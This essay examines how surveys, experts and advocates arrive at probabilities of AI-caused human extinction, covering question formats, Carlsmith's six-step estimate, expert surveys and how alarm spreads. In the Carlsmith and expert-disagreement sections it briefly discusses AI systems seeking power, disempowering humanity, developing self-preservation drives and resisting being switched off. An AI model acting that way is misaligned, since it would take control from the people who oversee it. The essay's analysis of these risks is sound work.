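Catastrophe either happens or doesn't, but that doesn't make its chance 50%, even when nothing else is known. The same reasoning would give a 50% chance that AI is what ends humanity, 50% that a pandemic is and 50% that nuclear war is, which adds up to 150%. Researchers can explain the numbers in advance, as in the survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), where respondents read that 50% means an event is as likely as not, and that 0% and 100% mean certainty. People with no view still need a "don't know" option.

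### Rounding and trouble with numbers

People also round their answers. Someone who believes the chance is 3% may type 5%, and someone who believes it is 96% may type 95% or 100%. Rounding hardly matters in the middle of the scale, but near the ends it can change the meaning of an answer. For example, an answer of 99% leaves a small chance of survival, but rounding it up to 100% leaves none.

Some respondents have more basic trouble with numbers. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites research in which 20% of German and US participants couldn't say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Almost 30% couldn't pick the biggest risk from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The odds format may make it easier to express a tiny probability, but more people misunderstand it.

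Bruine de Bruin and Carman measured *numeracy*, the ability to understand numbers and probabilities, with an eleven-question test. When people typed their answers, those with below-median scores used 0%, 50% and 100% about nine percentage points more often than the others. On the plain line the gap nearly disappeared, so part of the difference came from having to think up a number unaided.

Questions about superintelligence also require respondents to distinguish the probability of catastrophe if someone builds it from the probability of catastrophe overall. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) reprints a standard numeracy test with a question of this kind. In a town of 1,000 people, 500 sing in a choir, and 100 of the singers are men. Another 300 men don't sing. What is the probability that a randomly chosen man is in the choir? The answer is 25%, because 100 of the town's 400 men sing. Respondents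 can easily answer 20% instead, the probability that a choir member is a man. A respondent who makes the same mistake about superintelligence could give 90% as the chance of extinction when they mean the chance of extinction *if* a company builds it.

### How certain is "almost certain"?

Pollsters can avoid these problems with numbers by offering words, as Public First did, but people attach very different numbers to the same words. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes Kent's survey of 23 intelligence officers, who disagreed about the probabilities meant by common phrases in intelligence reports. It also describes a study by Doupnik and Richter in which German accountants assigned lower probabilities than American accountants to the expressions used in international accounting standards. Public First polled in Germany, France and Spain as well as in English-speaking countries,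 so a gap between countries in "almost certain" answers could come partly from how people understand the phrase.

The other options on a list also affect people's answers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) uses eleven phrases from an older study of human judgements by Mosteller and Youtz. On that list, "probable", "likely" and "very likely" fall between "even chance" and "almost certain", but Public First offered none of these three.

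One respondent may therefore tick "almost certain" at 80% and another only at 99%. Their answers look identical in the results, but the first person sees a 20% chance that humanity survives and the second sees 1%, a difference that could affect decisions such as whether to save for a pension. A pollster could narrow the range by printing a number beside the phrase, such as "almost certain (95% or more)". *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* cites evidence that combining words with numbers helps people reason about probability, though the number would bring back some of the rounding.

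### What this means for people who give high answers

The institute's survey doesn't justify dismissing the 17% who said "almost certain" as a product of the question, even though a change of format can shrink the median estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million. A median describes only the middle of a group, so a sample with either median can still include 17% who are nearly certain of catastrophe. About half of those who gave odds must have put the risk at 1 in 30 million or higher, and some could have answered 1 in 2, or even 1 in 1.

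Known errors can push high answers up or down. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one that pushes them down, the *end-of-scale effect*, which Baron and colleagues identified in 2014. Suppose a woman believes that catastrophe is 97% likely, but her answers vary by up to ten points with her mood. She might answer as low as 87% but can't go above 100%, so on average she will report less than she believes. Errors near zero push answers up for the same reason.

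Zhang and Maloney, whose work *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* covers, found a related pattern when people estimated frequencies from memory or from what they had just seen. Their estimates fitted a formula based on odds, which in its simplest form is

reported odds = (true odds)^γ,

where γ is below 1 if people pull their estimates towards the middle. With γ = 0.5, a frequency of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) becomes about 9%, and 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes about 91%. If people treat their own convictions as they treat frequencies, a percentage question would make doubters look more worried than they are and believers look less sure.

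Other errors inflate high answers. In the Dutch experiment, answers of 100% were four percentage points less common among people who used the plain line than among those who typed, even after rounding. Because the experiment assigned the versions at random, some of those who typed 100% would probably have chosen a lower figure if they had seen the whole range. On a verbal scale, expressive responding can also inflate the top answer. These opposing errors may not cancel out, and nobody has measured their sizes for beliefs about AI.

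It would help to ask for the "1-in-X" chance that humanity is still here in 2100, because survival is the rare event for someone who is nearly certain of extinction. A respondent who wrote 1 in 5 would be much less sure than "almost certain" suggests, while one who wrote 1 in 10,000 would be more certain than a whole-number percentage could show. Pollsters would need to vary the examples here too, since a list of very rare events might lead people to give tiny chances of survival, just as it may have led the institute's respondents to give tiny chances of extinction.

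### Unreliable numbers can still predict behaviour

Rodriguez asked Karger whether such results made him pessimistic about the exercise. Karger replied that a pessimist would throw out all the numbers, but that he found the puzzle exciting because people act on beliefs about rare events all the time. There is also good evidence that survey probabilities are informative even when their exact values are doubtful.

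In the Dutch study, people who gave themselves a higher chance of dying within ten years tended to be older and have more health problems. People who thought they were likely to catch flu without a vaccination were more likely to report four months later that they had been vaccinated. These relationships held for typed answers and for both lines. Where the versions differed, the lines usually did slightly better. Bruine de Bruin and Carman also cite studies in which verbal scales predicted behaviour as well as numerical ones did, so a pollster who offers words doesn't necessarily lose this information.

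Answers can predict behaviour without being accurate because prediction depends mostly on how people's answers rank against each other. Dividing everyone's estimate by 600,000 would leave that ranking unchanged. The institute's medians are weak evidence that relative judgements stay similar when the format changes. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. But these are group medians, and individuals may have changed rank.

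Health is also an easier subject, because people know their age, their diagnoses and whether they usually get a flu jab, and can base a probability on that knowledge. They have no such private information about superintelligence. Even on the 38 short-term questions that the Forecasting Research Institute checked from its tournament, experts and experienced forecasters did much better than educated members of the public. An inaccurate belief can still change what someone does if they hold it steadily, but an answer made up for the pollster and soon forgotten probably won't.

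The institute could test this with its existing data. The same people answered in percentages and then in odds, so it could check whether those who gave the highest percentages also gave the highest odds. If they did, researchers could use either format to identify who is more convinced, and compare how the most and least convinced people vote or save. To judge whether someone's choices make sense, they would still need to know the probability that person actually believes. Saving nothing for old age might be reasonable for someone who sees a 1% chance of living to need the money, but it would be reckless for someone who sees a 20% chance, even if both gave the same survey answer.

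## How experts and advocates arrive at a probability

Most poll respondents make up a probability of AI catastrophe on the spot, but researchers and campaigners who publish one have usually thought about it for longer. They look at how often comparable events have happened, multiply the chances of a series of steps, or adopt someone else's figure. How they set up the calculation can matter more than the numbers in it. For example, if six independent steps each have an even chance of going wrong, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6% if all six must go wrong to cause it, but 98.4% if all six must go right to prevent it.

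### Looking for comparable events

No AI system has ever wiped out a species, so a forecaster has to choose what else to base a probability on. Under *Laplace's rule of succession*, an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next one. Human beings have existed for about 300,000 years, so if each century is a trial, the chance of extinction in the coming century is about 1 in 3,000. But no superintelligence existed in any of those centuries. If a trial means building one, n is zero and the formula gives one half, which reflects only the absence of data.

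Other people compare superintelligence with the rise of human beings, who became more intelligent than chimpanzees and now decide whether they survive. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas engineers can shape many features of the systems they build. The answer again depends on which cases one counts, and nobody has a rule for choosing them.

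### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith, who wrote the report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gets his own estimate by breaking one kind of catastrophe into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. The last column shows the product of the percentages up to that step.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
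| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous harm, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

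Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, so he can multiply the percentages without assuming that the steps are independent.

The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to every step (capped at 100%) raises it to 12.7%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.6%. Choosing 40% over 50% is hard to defend for a claim about machines that nobody has built, so the method supports a range of roughly 2% to 13% better than a single figure of 5%. Carlsmith calls his figure "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The figure also leaves out every other way AI could cause a catastrophe, so his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

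Near certainty is hard to reach by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. Someone who is 95% sure of each step ends up at only 74% overall (0.95^6 ≈ 0.74), and would need to be about 99.1% sure of each step to reach 95%.

Yudkowsky considers this a defect of the method, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In principle, the number of steps shouldn't affect the result. If someone gives a step 40% and then splits it into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 63%, because 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40. In practice, people tend to give each part a cautious 50%, which reduces the 40% to 25%. They may also forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then people were bad at controlling it, which should raise the chance that they lose control altogether.

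There is no single correct list of steps, either. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Carlsmith added an appendix on the general problem.

### Six steps to 98.4%

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to cause catastrophe unless there is a specific reason to expect survival. In their 2025 book, they argue that engineers grow modern AI through training and do not design its motives, so a superintelligence would almost certainly end up with unintended aims. Very few such aims would leave room for humans once the system could use the Earth's matter and energy for other purposes. Its makers also could not learn from failure, because a method that had worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one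 that could kill them.

Their argument can be written as a list of things that must go right. Suppose that researchers have to find a way to give a system the aims they intend, and to check that it has worked. It has to keep working after the system becomes much more intelligent than its testers. Every leading company has to use it, governments have to stop anyone who refuses, and somebody has to catch the remaining mistakes in time. If each of these six things has an independent chance of 50%,

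P(survival) = 0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%, so P(catastrophe) ≈ 98.4%.

The list and the even chances are only illustrative, but they show how someone can be moderately hopeful about each part of a problem and still expect it to kill them.

They also help to explain why people who hold this view are rarely impressed by a single safety measure. According to the explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Yudkowsky thinks that humanity is at the bad end of a *logistic success curve*, which is S-shaped, nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. He puts the present chance of survival at about 0% and thinks that people would have to do better in several ways before it rose noticeably. Similarly, in the six-part example, making one part certain raises the chance of survival from 1.6% to only 3.1%. Making three certain raises it to 12.5%, and making five certain raises it to 50%.

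The obvious objection is that the six parts are not independent. If it turns out to be easy to control AI, most of them will probably go well, and if it is very hard, most will go badly. Suppose there is an even chance of living in an easy world, where each part succeeds 90% of the time, or a hard one, where each succeeds 10% of the time. Each part still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of survival is now

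0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%.

The probability of catastrophe has fallen from 98.4% to 73% without any change in the chance of success at each part.

The result also depends on the length of the list. Three parts at 50% each give an 87.5% chance of catastrophe, and ten give 99.9%, so a pessimist can get closer to certainty by listing more things that could go wrong. Some of the items may be substitutes for each other. If governments can stop reckless companies, it matters less whether every company is careful. If there were six independent safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working, and any one were enough to prevent catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.6%, because all six would have to fail.

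Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence without relying on a list, just as someone watching a beginner play a top chess program can predict who will win but not the moves. Allowing for correlation does little to reassure people who are already convinced that the problem is hard. In the example above, nearly all of the 27% chance of survival comes from the even chance that the problem is easy. For someone who puts that chance at 5%, the chance of survival falls to about 2.7%.

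These replies shift the disagreement to how hard the problem is, which is probably the right question, but they don't settle it. People can predict the result of the chess game because they have seen such programs win thousands of times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence do anything. The argument may also contain a mistake. Someone who is 80% sure that it is sound, and who would put catastrophe at 99% if it is and 10% if it isn't, should arrive at about 81% (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10). To be nearly certain of catastrophe, a person has to be nearly certain that the argument contains no serious error, and arguments about unprecedented technology seldom deserve that much trust.

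### Borrowing a number

Few people do these calculations themselves. It is much easier to adopt the estimate of someone who seems to know, and many such estimates were available in the autumn of 2026. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving gave no time span in the interview it cites. Williams reportedly meant the next three years, and only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who remembers the 70% but forgets the condition will take away a much bleaker forecast than Williams made.

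Even a short estimate can change as people repeat it. Hubinger wrote that the risk was above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes the risk as one of destruction "by 2030". Both may have confused his estimate with Coxon's warning about the end of the decade. The same risk is far more alarming when the period is less than half as long.

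Estimates can also differ in the outcome they cover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things carry on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of those alive, so we can infer almost nothing about the chance of extinction from the experts' estimates.

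Insiders who speak in public are not typical, either. Irving was one of twelve current and former laboratory employees whom Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed on video. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through personal contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. Another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10% or more and called that absurdly high.

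### What AI researchers answer

It is safer to defer to a large number of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

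The mean and the median differ so much because a minority gave very high answers. If nine researchers answered 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 75%, the median would be 5% but the mean would be about 16%, and over half of that mean would come from the person who said 75%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the real survey ran from 0% to 70%. If a journalist writes that "experts put the risk at 16%", most of those experts would consider the figure too high, but reporting 5% instead leaves out the people who are most worried.

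The research group AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

| Answers collected | What AI researchers were asked to estimate | Median | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | Grace and colleagues |
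| 2022 | The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | From future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | From human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | From future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | Grace and colleagues |
| December 2024 | From future AI advances | 10% | 18.3% | Portfolio |

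The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in researchers' answers, because researchers favour round numbers and the median tends to jump from one popular answer to the next. In the 2024 survey, 51% of the pooled answers to three versions of the question were at least 10%. If two or three researchers in every hundred had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have stayed below 10%.

In both 2022 and 2023, the survey also found that researchers gave higher probabilities when asked about AI destroying humanity through loss of control than when asked about AI destroying humanity in general. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were large enough that the 2023 gap is very unlikely to be chance. Describing how the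 disaster would happen probably makes it easier to imagine, which may be why those answers were higher.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey frames its question about extinction. Changing the wording shifts the mean by three points, which supports the criticism to some extent but is small compared with the spread of opinion. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

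A bigger worry is that the researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't. Only about 10% of those invited replied in 2024, down from 15% the year before. If 51% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but only 30% of those who didn't reply would have, the true share among everyone invited would be about 32% (0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 30). The survey could also understate the share. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew its names from.

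Even with these flaws, the surveys show that near certainty is rare among AI researchers. If the middle 90% of answers ended at 70%, only about one researcher in twenty gave a higher figure, compared with the 17% of American adults who chose "almost certain". The researchers' question was also broader, covering permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, which should have raised their answers.

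Most of the 17% therefore can't have got their belief by deferring to AI researchers as a group. They could have got it by deferring to a few researchers, but only if they trusted those few far more than the rest. Someone who averages Yampolskiy's 99% with the median researcher's 10% would have to give Yampolskiy about 96% of the weight to reach 95%. Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust a consensus, but that this field doesn't have one. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Anyone who defers has to choose whom to believe, and that choice requires some view of the arguments.

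A person who asks several chatbots may get a misleading impression of agreement. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. Nearly a fifth of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published estimates, which would mean that their answers are largely not independent.

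### What divides the experts

Experts who disagree about the overall probability also tend to disagree about many of the steps used to reach it. Field found two clusters of belief among the 111 experts he surveyed. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, people who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly. Those in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and academics averaged 2.93. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so their average is rough.

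These beliefs correspond to different steps in Carlsmith's chain. Someone who thinks that AI will remain a tool will give a low probability to its seeking power, and someone who trusts that people could switch it off will give a low probability to its disempowering everyone. Some experts also doubt the first step. In Field's sample, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. If one expert gives all six steps 90% and another gives them all 30%, their totals are 53% and 0.07%, so a threefold difference at each step becomes a 729-fold difference in the total. This may be how well-informed people arrive at estimates as far apart as LeCun's and Yampolskiy's without either making an arithmetic error.

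Researchers can think the risk substantial and still worry more about something else, just as some voters call extinction likely but don't name AI as a top issue. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently by University College London, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

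### Whether the numbers are any use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but under deep uncertainty any p(doom) is a personal judgement. They think governments should not use a judgement that nobody can check to justify burdensome restrictions on people who disagree with it. Shendruk adds that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific, which gives authority to a claim that would otherwise seem wild.

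Experts' answers to easier questions give this case some support. In the 2024 survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. The two dates should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it. They accept that such large effects of wording count against the accuracy of the forecasts, and that expertise in AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting.

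The usual defence is that people can't avoid having some estimate. Carlsmith points out that our actions express "bets" about the future whether or not we write down a forecast, and a government that ignores the risk is acting as if it were small. Suppose a precaution would cost $500 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the precaution is worth its price whenever the probability of extinction is above

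$500 billion ÷ (0.1 × $8,000 trillion) ≈ 0.06%.

The government then doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2% or 17%, because both are far above the threshold. A reader says much the same about those two figures in a comment on Hanania's article. But the government would need to know whether the risk is nearer 2% or 1 in 30 million, the public's median estimates in two different formats.

This calculation shows that a rough range can be enough to make a decision, but the assumption that the precaution would cut the risk by a tenth is as much a guess as the risk itself. A badly designed precaution could even increase the risk by handing the lead to a less careful developer. With so many lives at stake, almost any invented probability would also seem to justify the precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a p(doom) can't justify a policy by itself. But calling the estimates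 useless seems too strong, since making one at least forces people to say which steps they doubt. A low estimate isn't an argument against precautions, either, because the forecaster may be assuming that governments will take them.

The middle half of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave answers between 1% and 25%. In private life, a probability in that range might justify expensive precautions, but it would not justify living as though catastrophe were certain, because even at 25% the odds of avoiding it are three to one.

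### Why nobody can score the forecast or collect on the bet

Forecasters normally check their accuracy by comparing their predictions with events. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction by 2040 at 90% will score 0.81 if humanity survives and 0.01 if it doesn't, but nobody would be alive to record the second score. A forecast of 0% will therefore always get the best recorded score, whatever the real risk was.

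Survival is still some evidence against a forecaster who set a deadline. Suppose someone is equally inclined to believe two forecasters, one who puts the risk over the next three years at 70% and one who puts it at 1%. If everyone is alive at the end, her trust in the first should fall from 50% to about 23% (0.15 ÷ 0.645). Some philosophers would dispute this, because she could not have observed the other outcome. Conditional forecasts may never be tested. Williams's 70%, for example, no longer applies if governments regulate AI or companies slow down together.

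Researchers can get around part of the problem by scoring predictions about earlier events. A chain like Carlsmith's helps because people would still be alive to check whether AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* similarly includes forecasts of when governments will restrict AI models and whether large democracies will become authoritarian. Forecasters who do well on such questions deserve more attention, though skill at predicting regulation may not carry over to predicting extinction.

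Betting has the same flaw as scoring. A bet that pays out on human extinction is worthless to the winner, so nobody has a selfish reason to buy one, and its price would stay close to zero even if every trader expected to die. Ordinary market prices are also hard to read as evidence of what people believe, for partly related reasons. The usual solution for bets is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans were still living on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030.

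Such a bet is weak evidence of how certain the pessimist is. It works like a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone short of cash might accept without expecting the world to end. Someone who puts the risk at 60% and someone who puts it at 99% would also both expect to gain from it. To tell them apart, the lender would have to demand much more. Ignoring interest, someone who gives catastrophe a probability p should be willing to repay up to 1/(1 − p) dollars for every dollar received now. That is $2 at 50%, $20 at 95% and $64 at 98.4%. But a pessimist who borrowed $10,000 at the $64 rate would owe $640,000 if the world survived, and would probably have spent the money by then, so few people would be likely to lend it.

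## How the belief spreads and persists

Few people work out a probability of AI catastrophe for themselves, so most of those who are nearly certain of it probably got the belief elsewhere, perhaps through the news, a trusted or powerful person, a striking event, or a close community where many people already held it. Researchers have run good experiments on news about AI, but much of what they know about the other routes comes from older scares over chemicals and nuclear power.

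### Amplification and cascades

Some hazards that experts consider minor cause enormous alarm. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power around the world.

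The social amplification of risk framework compares society to a stereo receiver, which can strengthen or weaken a signal. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends all act as "amplification stations". Each receives a message about a risk, drops parts of it, adds others and passes on the result. People then respond, perhaps by protesting or by refusing to buy a product, and their response can alarm others. The effects can spread well beyond the original hazard. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, fell by over 25%.

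The signal can also fade, as it did in the 1980s, when the public took little interest in indoor radon or in driving without a seat belt, although both dangers were well documented. A framework that allows for both outcomes is hard to refute, and Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it would ever predict which risks cause alarm. A similarly titled study of 128 hazard events, *Social amplification of risk*, found that amplification did much to shape the social and economic damage, but also that it was systematically related to features of the hazards themselves, so alarm is not arbitrary. Amplified concern is also not necessarily exaggerated, especially about superintelligence, because experts have no agreed estimate of the risk to compare it with.

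In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how alarm can reinforce itself through an *availability cascade*. When people express a belief, examples and arguments for it become easier to recall, so it seems more plausible to others, who then express it too. Some people join in because they infer that a widely held belief is probably true, and others because they want approval or are afraid of looking callous or stupid.

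The first motive can mislead a whole town even if everyone reasons well. Suppose neighbours take turns saying whether a waste dump is dangerous, and each has a private hunch with a two-thirds chance of being right. If the dump is safe, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two speakers both have the wrong hunch and call it dangerous. The third speaker's hunch is that it is safe, but she also calls it dangerous because two hunches outweigh one. Her statement adds no new information, so everyone after her does the same, and a hundred people can end up agreeing based on two hunches.

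The second motive, wanting to fit in, makes the agreement even less informative, because some of the speakers don't believe what they are saying. It probably matters more at a dinner party or in an office than in an anonymous online poll. It can also lead people to hide the belief, so an employee who privately expects catastrophe may say nothing if colleagues would laugh.

Beliefs picked up this way can still be very strong. Kuran and Sunstein discuss Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where chemical waste caused a national scare in the late 1970s. A resident who sobbed on television had never tested the water and relied on acquaintances and the news. Kuran and Sunstein point out that someone like her may be entirely convinced that the pollution will kill anyone who stays. People who are nearly certain of AI catastrophe could likewise be sincere without having examined the arguments.

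Activists can start a cascade on purpose by drawing attention to a vivid case. Kuran and Sunstein call such people "availability entrepreneurs", a label that would fit both the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement and industry lobbyists who warn of losing to China. The label doesn't imply bad faith, and such campaigns sometimes alert the public to a serious problem it had ignored. A cascade can also lead people to dismiss a grave danger.

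### What a few headlines can do

News about AI became more alarming after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared 400 sentences from news articles that mentioned danger, half from before the release and half from after. Two people, working independently, judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the earlier sentences, and in 64% and 67.5% of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. Vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. Some readers may have taken these as hints of catastrophe, but the coverage was far from a steady message that everyone will die.

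The best evidence on how such news affects people comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the US and the UK. Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing, and then asked them to rate what AI might do. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison.

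Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential-risk headlines differed from those of people who read nothing.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
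| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, about three would pass that test by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so they adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons.

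The headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only result that suggested a reduction was a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely.

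The effect on beliefs about catastrophe was small. The average rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if 28 people in every hundred moved up one point and nobody else moved. The question also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the outcome. Someone who learned from a headline that AI *could* wipe out humanity would therefore give a higher rating, even if they were still fairly sure that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the question combined different judgements, which is one reason they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments.

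Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news, and the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted beyond the survey. A reader who sees such headlines every day might become far more alarmed, or might stop noticing them. Although the headlines didn't distract individuals from present harms, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from those harms.

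### Hearing it from an expert

A warning may be more persuasive when it comes from someone who has worked on the problem for years. On 11 March 2026 Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including the argument that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered anonymous surveys before and after the event.

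Before and after the event, people answered an adapted version of the AI researchers' question about extinction or disempowerment, which told them to assume that companies go on developing AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of people stayed in the same band. Among the rest, 29 moved up and six moved down.

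People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

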